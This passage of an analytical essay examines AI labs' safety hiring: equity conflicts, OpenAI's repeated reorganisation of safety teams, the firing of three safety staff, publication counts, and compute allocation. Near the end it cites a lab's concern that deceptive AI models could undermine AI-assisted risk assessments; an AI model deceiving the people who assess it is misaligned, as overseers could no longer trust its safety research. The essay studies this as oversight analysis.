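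Equity can make safety staff more independent, but only once they have been able to sell it. A researcher who has sold shares for several million dollars can afford to resign in protest or take a low-paid job at a non-profit. Before employees can sell, a large holding gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Anthropic's donation scheme complicates the argument. In 2024 the company offered to match employees' equity donations three to one, on up to half of their grant. An employee with $1 million in shares could give away $500,000 and have Anthropic add $1.5 million, so that charity received $2 million and the employee kept $500,000. This halves the employee's personal stake, but the value of the $2 million donation also depends on the share price, at least until the charity sells. Someone who plans to fund AI safety research this way could come to see the company's growth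 as good for safety. Anthropic's 2026 postings still mention donation matching but give no ratio.

The conflict of interest created by owning company shares matters most for people who help decide whether a model is safe enough to release, such as an executive who signs off on a risk report or the person who leads the evaluations behind it. A junior interpretability researcher's shares are unlikely to affect a launch because the researcher has little influence over it.

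Pay parity can conflict with the independence of safety staff when pay includes equity. If safety researchers get as much equity as capabilities researchers, they have the same financial interest in the company's growth, but if they get less, safety becomes a worse-paid career. A lab could avoid this tradeoff by paying its launch reviewers the full value of their equity grants in cash instead. At OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025, that would cost about $1.5 million a year per reviewer on top of salary, which is expensive but affordable for a small team.

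## Whether advertised safety roles become lasting teams

A lab can advertise a safety job, fill it at a high salary and still reorganise it within months. OpenAI hired a Head of Preparedness in February 2026, and by August that person had moved to other work. Such changes can appear in staffing records but seldom appear on a careers page. However, counts of safety staff are rough, and most detailed reporting is about OpenAI.

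### How many people do safety work

The best-known estimate comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column. Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The column is paywalled, so these figures come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a site that curates AI news.

Mentat points out that Olson's estimate comes without a definition of a safety role. Depending on the definition, safety's share of Anthropic's openings in May 2026 could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Olson's figure is near the bottom of that range, so she may have counted mostly researchers and left out the people who catch scammers or write compliance reports. If she left out 400 trust and safety staff across the four labs, adding them would double the share to 7%. A count of full-time safety staff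 also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety.

Companies differ widely from the average. Mentat cites reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI. If those numbers come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them, fewer than OpenAI alone. That would be surprising, given how many safety jobs Anthropic advertises. More likely, the 200 comes from a different source that defines safety staff more broadly.

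Older figures for OpenAI are also hard to compare with recent ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. The 200 reported in 2026, less than two years later, is about twelve times as many, but most of the gap is probably due to definitions, because Kokotajlo counted only people working on the dangers of future, much more capable systems. His numbers are better evidence of the fall in 2024, since he presumably counted the same kind of work both times. Fortune also named ten people who had left, including the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman.

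Many people outside the safety teams care about these risks too. The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026) says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, about twice the reported number of safety staff. Signing a petition takes far less work than safety research, so the signatures don't make up for a small safety team, but they do suggest that the number of safety staff understates how many employees might object to a reckless launch.

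The share could also fall without anyone leaving. Mentat notes a report, three days after Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did, OpenAI would need almost 200 more safety staff to keep the same proportion.

### Following one job for eight months

On 27 December 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on severe risks from its models. The job paid $555,000 plus equity, as Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025).

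The top post on OpenAI's Preparedness team was open because earlier heads had moved to other jobs. OpenAI formed the team in 2023 and reassigned its head, Aleksander Madry, in July 2024. Rogelberg describes Madry's new job as work on AI reasoning, with safety as a related part. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela also led the team for a time, but he was OpenAI's head of recruiting when the advertisement appeared, according to Quartz.

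OpenAI wanted a new head to run the technical strategy behind its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The new head would combine tests of dangerous abilities, analyses of how an attacker might use them, and safeguards into one process that could keep up with product launches. The work covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Under the framework, severe harm means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

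The job came with less formal power than this description suggests. According to Quartz, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. The Head of Preparedness would therefore strongly influence the evidence for a launch but wouldn't make the final decision.

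OpenAI filled the post quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* reported the appointment on 3 February 2026, 38 days after Altman's announcement. At the rates Davis and colleagues estimated for stable US workplaces, the average vacancy would last 50 to 100 days. OpenAI evidently meant to hire someone, and may have had a candidate in mind before it advertised. The appointment moved an experienced person from one lab to another, so it added no one to the frontier labs' combined safety staff.

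The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, held the post for about six months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, but this is disputed. Engadget repeated the report, then apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, Scandinaro would now focus on the implications of AI that improves itself. This is still safety work, but it covers only one of the three risks in the original job.

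OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on more than the headlines suggest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that OpenAI didn't dispute that the work had been divided by type of risk. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, is therefore the closest to a successor, but also runs the company's other safety teams.

Engadget reported that OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The first explanation suggests less management and the second suggests more safety work inside other teams, but OpenAI could want both.

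When OpenAI advertised the role in December, it wanted an expert on severe risks and was willing to pay a great deal for one. By the end of the summer, there was no longer one person in charge of those risks.

### What happened to OpenAI's earlier teams

Preparedness was at least the fourth OpenAI team concerned with the risks or purpose of advanced AI to close or change shape since 2024.

| Team | Formed | Closed | What happened to the staff or work |
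|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned and the remaining work moved into other research |
| AGI Readiness | Before 2024 | October 2024 | Its leader left and other teams absorbed the work |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | 2023 | Disputed | Separate leaders for each risk from July 2026 |

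Superalignment had the strongest public commitment behind it. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, according to Lawfare. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it almost immediately. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

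OpenAI described the closure as integrating the group into its wider research. The company later advertised alignment jobs, kept its Preparedness Framework and recruited well-known safety researchers, so a Lawfare article goes too far in concluding that it had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. But the closure made the computing pledge almost impossible to check. Outsiders could at least ask members of a separate team whether they had received their share, but once the work is spread across the company, OpenAI can count almost any experiment with a safety benefit towards the 20%.

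OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. When its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, he said the team's economic researchers would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune noted that he didn't say how the company would reassign the others. A close colleague of Brundage's left soon afterwards and gave the team's closure as one reason. OpenAI's economic research continued, but Tom Cunningham later quit, complaining that it was turning into advocacy for the company. His complaint suggests that research can continue after a reorganisation but lose some of its independence.

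It is debatable whether Mission Alignment was a safety team. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's description of a group that would keep AI systems safe and in line with human values. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* said its purpose was to promote the company's mission, which sounds more like communications. If Platformer's description is right, the team's closure is weak evidence about safety research. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later, according to Gizmodo.

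OpenAI's safety leadership has also changed. Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng, and left in July 2026 when the company moved the safety teams under its vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. WIRED reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety.

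Chen's reason is credible. If a lab releases a model every few weeks, a separate safety team that sees it only at the end will struggle to keep up. But the responsible AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said that reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed to get anything done. A new head of safety has to learn which executives will listen and which engineers will help, and may have little time to use that knowledge before the next reorganisation.

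A job posting can stay open longer than a company's safety teams last. If FirstIn's dates are right, OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* posting had been open for 3.2 years by August 2026, longer than its Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams lasted combined. Someone who followed only that posting would have seen steady demand for the same kind of researcher throughout.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

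Anthropic's workforce grew roughly tenfold between December 2023 and May 2026, so its safety staff would also have had to grow roughly tenfold to remain the same share of the company. They may have, but the company's total headcount doesn't show whether they did. Anthropic's many safeguards openings make it very likely that the number of safety staff grew, but they are much weaker evidence about the share.

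The best evidence of continuity at Google DeepMind is that Rohin Shah's AGI safety team was still recruiting under its own name in July 2026, even though it had shifted its effort towards putting safety methods into Gemini. OpenAI, by contrast, often changed its teams while continuing at least some of their work. An applicant who values stable colleagues and managers might reasonably prefer Google DeepMind, even at a lower base salary.

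News coverage may partly explain the contrast. Reporters follow OpenAI's reorganisations closely, and its former staff often explain publicly why they left. A similar change inside a company as large as Google might go unreported. Some departures also benefit a rival's safety team. For example, Tomek Korbak and Scandinaro both worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's dismissals suggest about the limits of the job

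The three safety staff OpenAI fired in October 2026, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were the kind of people safety postings are meant to attract. Korbak had a PhD on aligning language models, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

OpenAI accuses the three safety team members it fired of mishandling sensitive information, and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR, which it had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

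The former employees describe three different situations. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, for instance by reading the text it produces while it thinks. He says board members and senior executives knew about the work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In a post on X reported by the Associated Press, he wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate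 interests.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and says the department failed to do so. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three also deny leaking information for an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model.

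Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a written rule while doing what their managers have encouraged, especially in an investigation with no precedent. Wang's case might have led to discipline at any company and had little to do with safety research, although dismissal would seem harsh if her account is complete. OpenAI may know facts that it can't publish without exposing more confidential information, but its silence also prevents the remaining staff from learning which conduct was unacceptable.

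That uncertainty matters most for jobs that involve outsiders. A researcher who only runs experiments inside the company rarely has to decide what an auditor may see, while Korbak presumably had to decide this often. A careful person in a job like Korbak's might now ask for written approval before every conversation with outsiders, or tell them less. Either would slow down an outside investigation, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

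OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what staff may share with outside evaluators, as the three requested. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The former employees' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end such partnerships will look less justified if METR or a comparable group gets that access, and their account will become more believable if none does.

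Around the same time, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The timing alone doesn't connect his resignation to the dismissals. But if OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, these four departures reduced the headcount by only 2%, even though they included the technical contact for an outside audit and the person who led transparency work.

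### Whether closing a team ends its work

OpenAI's defenders can reply that closing a safety team may spread its work to other teams instead of ending it. When a company has a separate safety team, its other employees may stop taking responsibility for safety. Google DeepMind wants its safety researchers to work closely with product teams, and few people see that as giving up on safety.

The reply is strongest for Preparedness. On 1 September 2026, a month after the reported closure, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had given that designation, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. Somebody was clearly still running the tests and applying the policy. However, much of that assessment probably began before the reorganisation, so later models will be better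 evidence of whether the work has continued.

The reply is harder to assess for the other teams. Seven Mission Alignment employees moved to other teams, but that doesn't show what they worked on next. The AGI Readiness economists clearly had a new team, but it's unclear whether their former colleagues kept their research topics. Work that depends on a few experts can't spread through a company after they leave, and Superalignment lost both its leaders. Kokotajlo's count suggests that many other AGI safety researchers also left OpenAI that year.

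Outsiders could test a lab's claim that it has spread safety work across other teams by tracking people instead of team names. Suppose a lab closes a team of ten. If eight still do similar safety work there a year later and one executive is clearly responsible for it, the lab has probably spread the work. If four have left and four are building products, the lab has mostly ended the work. Outsiders could check this roughly using professional profiles and the author lists of papers, though people who don't publish would be hard to track.

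Such records would also help readers judge new advertisements. If a lab's safety researchers usually stay for years and keep working on the same subject through reorganisations, its next posting deserves more trust than an identical one from a lab where they don't. An applicant can ask in an interview who held the job before, how long they stayed and what they do now.

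## Whether hiring patterns predict which research gets done

If a lab advertises for interpretability researchers this year, it seems reasonable to expect more interpretability papers from it next year or the year after. That expectation depends on five steps:

1. The lab wants work on a topic and writes a role around it.
2. The hiring criteria bring in someone who can do the work and wants to.
3. Managers let the new hire work on the topic and provide enough computing power.
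4. The work produces a result.
5. The lab publishes it.

A job posting may not lead to published research on the topic it describes. A posting may cover several teams, so the topic isn't settled when the lab writes it. The job may stay unfilled. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team ten months after announcing it, too soon for many hires to finish a large project. The research may disappoint, as Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders mostly did. And a lab's publication rules may prevent it from publishing a good result.

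If each step between a posting and a paper had an independent 80% chance of happening, only about a third of postings would lead to a paper on the advertised topic. The 80% is invented, and the steps probably fail together, because a lab that loses interest in a topic is likely to stop funding it and publishing on it at about the same time.

Postings could also predict research even if hiring had no effect on it. A team that already trains deceptive models to study them will mention this work in its next advertisement, and will probably publish more of it whether or not anyone new joins. The harder test is whether an outsider can learn anything from the postings that isn't in the lab's recent papers.

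### What the labs published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. The researchers counted papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there, and sorted each into the best fit among 11 categories.

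Four categories made up 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, with 31, was better use of human feedback, which includes ways to train models on tasks where people struggle to judge the answers. Interpretability had 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. Two categories had none: multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it has goals its developer doesn't want.

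Delaney and colleagues explained this spread by incentives and didn't look at hiring. They asked whether research on each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. By these criteria, companies have a strong incentive to work on training with human feedback, which began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. They have little incentive to study model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. That research could alarm the public and encourage new regulation, and a court might more easily find a company negligent if its own research had shown that its products could be unsafe.

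On this basis they expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design" (alternatives to today's deep learning that might be safer from the start). They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model).

The 2026 postings fit some of this. Google DeepMind's safety team lists control of agents among its hiring priorities, and one of OpenAI's alignment methods trains models to confess their mistakes. But Anthropic's main alignment posting lists model organisms as an example task, and OpenAI is recruiting someone to build realistic demonstrations of AI systems going badly wrong. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left staff and leaders' values out of their analysis, though they said Anthropic might continue with model organisms against its incentives. Anthropic has done so, at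 least in its recruitment. This is modest evidence that what a lab's researchers care about affects the topics it chooses, as the hiring account predicts.

### Research on harms after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample and a broader definition of safety. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

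The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly of models not yet in public use. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'.

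The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which are about capabilities, and not of their safety papers alone. With credit divided among authors, it comes to 67 of 1,527 papers. Safety papers of every kind made up only 16% of that total, or about 240. The universities' share was also low, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation.

The gap is wider on some individual topics. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published eight, although universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. Keyword searches are crude, though. A paper on people falling in love with chatbots wouldn't match the keyword list for behavioural risks unless it used a word such as "addictive" or "persuasion".

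Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and a philosophy that puts catastrophic risks first. That philosophy is probably connected to hiring. Google DeepMind's safety team screens applicants for concern about extreme risks, and a team chosen this way is unlikely to spend its time on copyright.

### Newer counts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a more recent count. The count includes technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations and the documents that companies publish about each new model.

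| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The Chinese company Alibaba had four publications, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral had none. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch, and the institute added the rest. Any change after that date may therefore be partly due to a different person deciding what counts.

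OpenAI published more of this research than either of its main rivals in 2024, the same year many of its safety researchers left. Its count then fell from 12 papers to 9. This delay would make sense if papers reflect the staff a lab had a year earlier, but a difference of three papers could easily be chance.

Google DeepMind's paper count fell from 13 to 9 over two years, although its AGI safety team kept recruiting. The team's move towards production work and the company's tighter publication rules could each reduce the number of papers without reducing the amount of safety work.

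*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), published on the personal website fi-le.net, measured the share of the labs' publications that were about safety. It used a Gemini model to classify, from their titles alone, 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

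The author was surprised by the result for Anthropic and suggested that its product teams might have started to post more. The Future of Life Institute's figures support this explanation, since Anthropic's safety publications nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The number of safety publications can grow while their share of the company's total shrinks, and the same is true of safety job openings. The comparison between companies is weaker, because an entry in an index of papers isn't equivalent to a post on a company's blog, and titles can be misleading.

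### Topics advertised and topics published

The next table compares Delaney and colleagues' count with the jobs and hiring priorities that the labs advertised in 2026.

| Topic | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Advertised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 31 | Oversight of more capable systems at Google DeepMind |
| Interpretability | 19 | Three openings at Anthropic and a priority at Google DeepMind |
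| Robustness | 10 | A research job at OpenAI |
| Evaluations | 9 | A duty in nine of the eleven postings |
| Honesty | 3 | Alignment jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Model organisms | 1 | An example task at Anthropic |
| Control | 0 | A priority at Google DeepMind |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Not the main subject of any of the eleven postings |

The four topics with the most papers are all ones the labs still recruit for. This only weakly supports the claim that hiring predicts research, since the papers came first. The rows for honesty, model organisms and control are more interesting because the labs had published little on these topics by mid-2024 and were advertising jobs in them two years later. If hiring predicts research, these topics should make up a much larger share of the labs' papers in 2026 and 2027.

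The biggest mismatch between hiring and published research is in safeguards work. Anthropic advertises far more jobs there than in alignment research, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. Safeguards staff mostly build classifiers, run investigations and ban accounts, and, like security staff, they have good reason to keep their methods private. Compliance staff write reports for regulators. Counting papers is therefore the wrong way to measure the output of most safety jobs Anthropic advertises.

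Some published work doesn't match any of the eleven postings. Anthropic's research page describes regular reports on how people use Claude, and an experiment in which Claude bought, sold and negotiated on behalf of the company's employees. The experiment is close to multi-agent safety, so that topic may be getting more attention than the table suggests. Both show that a lab can study what happens when people use its models, although usage reports aren't research on harm.

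Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with AI, and emotional dependence on chatbots isn't the main subject of any of the eleven postings. The harm may be serious. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users' self-harm before their suicides. Trust and safety staff may be working on emotional dependence, but a company facing such a lawsuit has a reason not to publish evidence that its product causes it.

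Unpublished work distorts comparisons between hiring and published research, and it affects some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, whereas some research on attacks is safer kept private. Suppose a lab hires ten people for each topic and each group finishes ten projects, but the lab publishes eight of the interpretability projects and two of those on attacks. An outsider would conclude that the interpretability hires were four times as productive, or that the lab had lost interest in attacks. If the lab then changed its publishing rules, its research priorities would appear to have changed too.

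### One set of forecasts

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* uses postings to predict what the labs would do over the following six to twelve months. For Anthropic, it predicts major publications on interpretability and more visible safety features in Claude, such as honesty, detection of uncertainty and better-calibrated confidence. If it dates from around the end of 2025, that period is almost over.

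Interpretability did remain prominent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers treated it as one of the dominant approaches to safety, and the institute advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously. But this was easy to predict without looking at job postings, because interpretability already made up 24% of the papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, and the newsletter itself cited Anthropic's well-known interpretability papers from 2024 and 2025. Safety publications overall also show no sign of accelerating. Eight in five months is a rate of about 19 a year, compared with 20 in 2025.

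The forecast about safety features was partly right. Safeguards became much more visible in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic later released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. This fits the newsletter's observation that Anthropic was hiring machine learning engineers for safeguards. But safeguards are different from honesty and calibration, neither of which appears among the institute's highlights of Anthropic's progress. One of the clearest honesty projects in the 2026 postings is OpenAI's work on confessions.

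The newsletter was less accurate about the other two labs' safety work. It questioned OpenAI's commitment to safety and called Google DeepMind's investment in it nothing noteworthy. From January to May 2026, Anthropic had eight safety publications, Google DeepMind seven and OpenAI five. The newsletter was right that Anthropic came first, but its reading of the postings suggested a far bigger gap. Five months is a short period, and some of this research must have started before the newsletter appeared, so these figures are better evidence of what the labs were already doing than of the effect of their new hires.

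Most of these forecasts are also too vague to score. A forecast such as "at least ten interpretability papers from Anthropic by December 2026, with 70% confidence" would have been much more useful than a prediction of major publications, especially alongside a second forecast based only on the previous year's papers.

### Computing power as a rival predictor

Safety researchers at a frontier lab need specialised chips, and the experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that a lab can hire people without giving them enough. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never got close to this amount. The team received an ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its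 requests for more. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but has said elsewhere that it continues to uphold the commitment.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Even if the team had received the full 20%, its share of OpenAI's computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 total would be about 7% of the total a year later and 2% after two years.

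Superalignment had about 25 people left when OpenAI dissolved it. The team had published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. An outsider who knew about the team's recruitment could have predicted the subject of its research fairly well, but would have needed to know its computing budget to predict the scale. This is only one team, but it seems plausible that the same is true of others, since researchers choose the questions but can only run experiments as large as their chips allow.

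Allocating computing power to safety research is also a bigger commitment than advertising a job, because other users have to give it up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the starting scenario, capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%, so any increase for safety has to come from capability research or customers.

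If the resources come from serving customers, the service gets worse for a while, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If they come from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability, but the world is also exposed to each level's risks for longer, and customers wait longer for better models. Halving capability research's share of resources would delay the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by about four months.

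The better source of computing power for safety work depends on the lab. In the model's main case, that power should come from capability research if such research uses more than 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that extra computing power for safety should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The model's risk figures also come from one hypothetical scenario, and different assumptions about how customers value the service can reverse the conclusion.

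A lab can open ten alignment jobs without deciding how much compute the new hires will get. Giving those ten people 5% of its chips would leave fewer for either its customers or its capability teams.

Gan also has to assume how much safety research benefits from computing power. The rate of learning, *y*, depends on the share of computing power that safety research gets, *s*, relative to its starting share, *s*<sub>0</sub>:

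*y* = ½ + ½√(*s*/*s*<sub>0</sub>)

At the starting share, *y* is 1. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as learning from models that are already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it raises the rate by half. None of this is measured. The formula also has no term for the number or skill of the researchers, so it can't be used to compare the benefit of extra chips with that of extra staff, and each is probably much less useful without the other.

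Computing power is hard for outsiders to use as a predictor because they can rarely see who gets it. Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but this covers a single week in 2026 and relies on best-effort labels. If research uses between 60% and 73% of Anthropic's computing power, safety gets about 4% of the total. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and doesn't plan by individual workload, so even the company may not have a reliable figure for earlier years. A figure for safety as a whole also wouldn't show which safety topics got the computing power. Job postings are a weaker commitment than computing power, but they are public, detailed and available every day.

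### When AI systems do some of the research

If each researcher can direct many AI agents, hiring matters less for how much research a lab produces, and computing power becomes a better predictor. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate, which would mean 64-fold growth in six months, probably can't last, but no lab can expand its staff nearly that fast. Two teams of ten with the same job descriptions could produce very different amounts of research if one has a much bigger budget for agents.

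AI agents could also weaken the link between job postings and research topics. Hiring takes months, and a new researcher with years of experience in interpretability is likely to keep working on it, but a manager can move agents from interpretability to robustness in an afternoon. As agents do more of the work, postings will become outdated sooner as a guide to what a team does.

People still have to choose the questions, however. For example, Gan, the paper's only author, used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, but directed the work and took responsibility for it. If safety research goes this way, labs will need fewer people to run experiments, and the interests of the few who decide what to study will matter more. Postings for those people could then become more informative about research topics, if labs advertise such senior jobs at all.

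Labs also have a special reason to keep people involved in safety research, because the agents are the kind of system that research is meant to check. In passages of its scaling policy quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says it expects AI to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, but acknowledges that models capable of deception could undermine those assessments. A lab that takes this risk seriously will need staff who can tell when an agent's safety research is wrong, so job postings for such staff would be a good sign that a lab takes it seriously.

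### A study that would test the claim

A proper test would compare old postings with the research each lab later published. Epoch AI's archive could supply the postings for Anthropic and OpenAI, and saved copies of careers pages could supply them for Google DeepMind. Two coders would sort each listed duty by topic without seeing the lab's later publications. They would leave out template text and give less weight to permanently open postings.

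The researchers would then trace the people each lab hired and record each person's previous research topic, start date and later work. Finally, they would count the lab's publications on each topic 6, 12, 18 and 24 months after the postings, because nobody knows how long it should take for hiring to show up in publications. The count should include technical reports and released code as well as papers, or it would miss much of the work on evaluations and safeguards.

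A simple model for one lab would be

*R<sub>k,t+h</sub>* = *a* + *bR<sub>k,t</sub>* + *cJ<sub>k,t</sub>* + *dF<sub>k,t+h</sub>* + *e<sub>k,t+h</sub>*

Here *R* is the number of publications on topic *k*, *J* is the number of advertised duties on that topic, *F* is the amount of research on it in the whole field, *t* is the date of the postings, *h* is the delay and *e* covers everything else. If *c* is clearly above zero, postings help predict research beyond what the lab's past publications and field-wide trends predict alone. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, which is the sort of data needed for *F*, although someone would have to sort them into the same topics and remove the lab's own papers.

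A positive *c* still wouldn't prove that hiring caused the research. Managers who become interested in control might advertise for control researchers and also tell their current staff to work on it. Comparing postings that led to a hire with similar ones that the lab never filled would help separate these explanations. The hire probably mattered if control papers increase only where a control researcher joined, but the managers' interest is the better explanation if they increase just as much where the job stayed empty. The comparison would be imperfect because labs may try harder to fill the jobs they care about most.

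The main practical problem is the small number of papers. The Future of Life Institute counted 20 Anthropic publications for 2025, an average of 2.5 for each of eight topics, so a topic could go from two papers to four by chance. The study would need a broader collection of publications and several years of postings, and would still detect only fairly large effects. With a delay of up to two years, postings from late 2026 couldn't be fully checked until late 2028.
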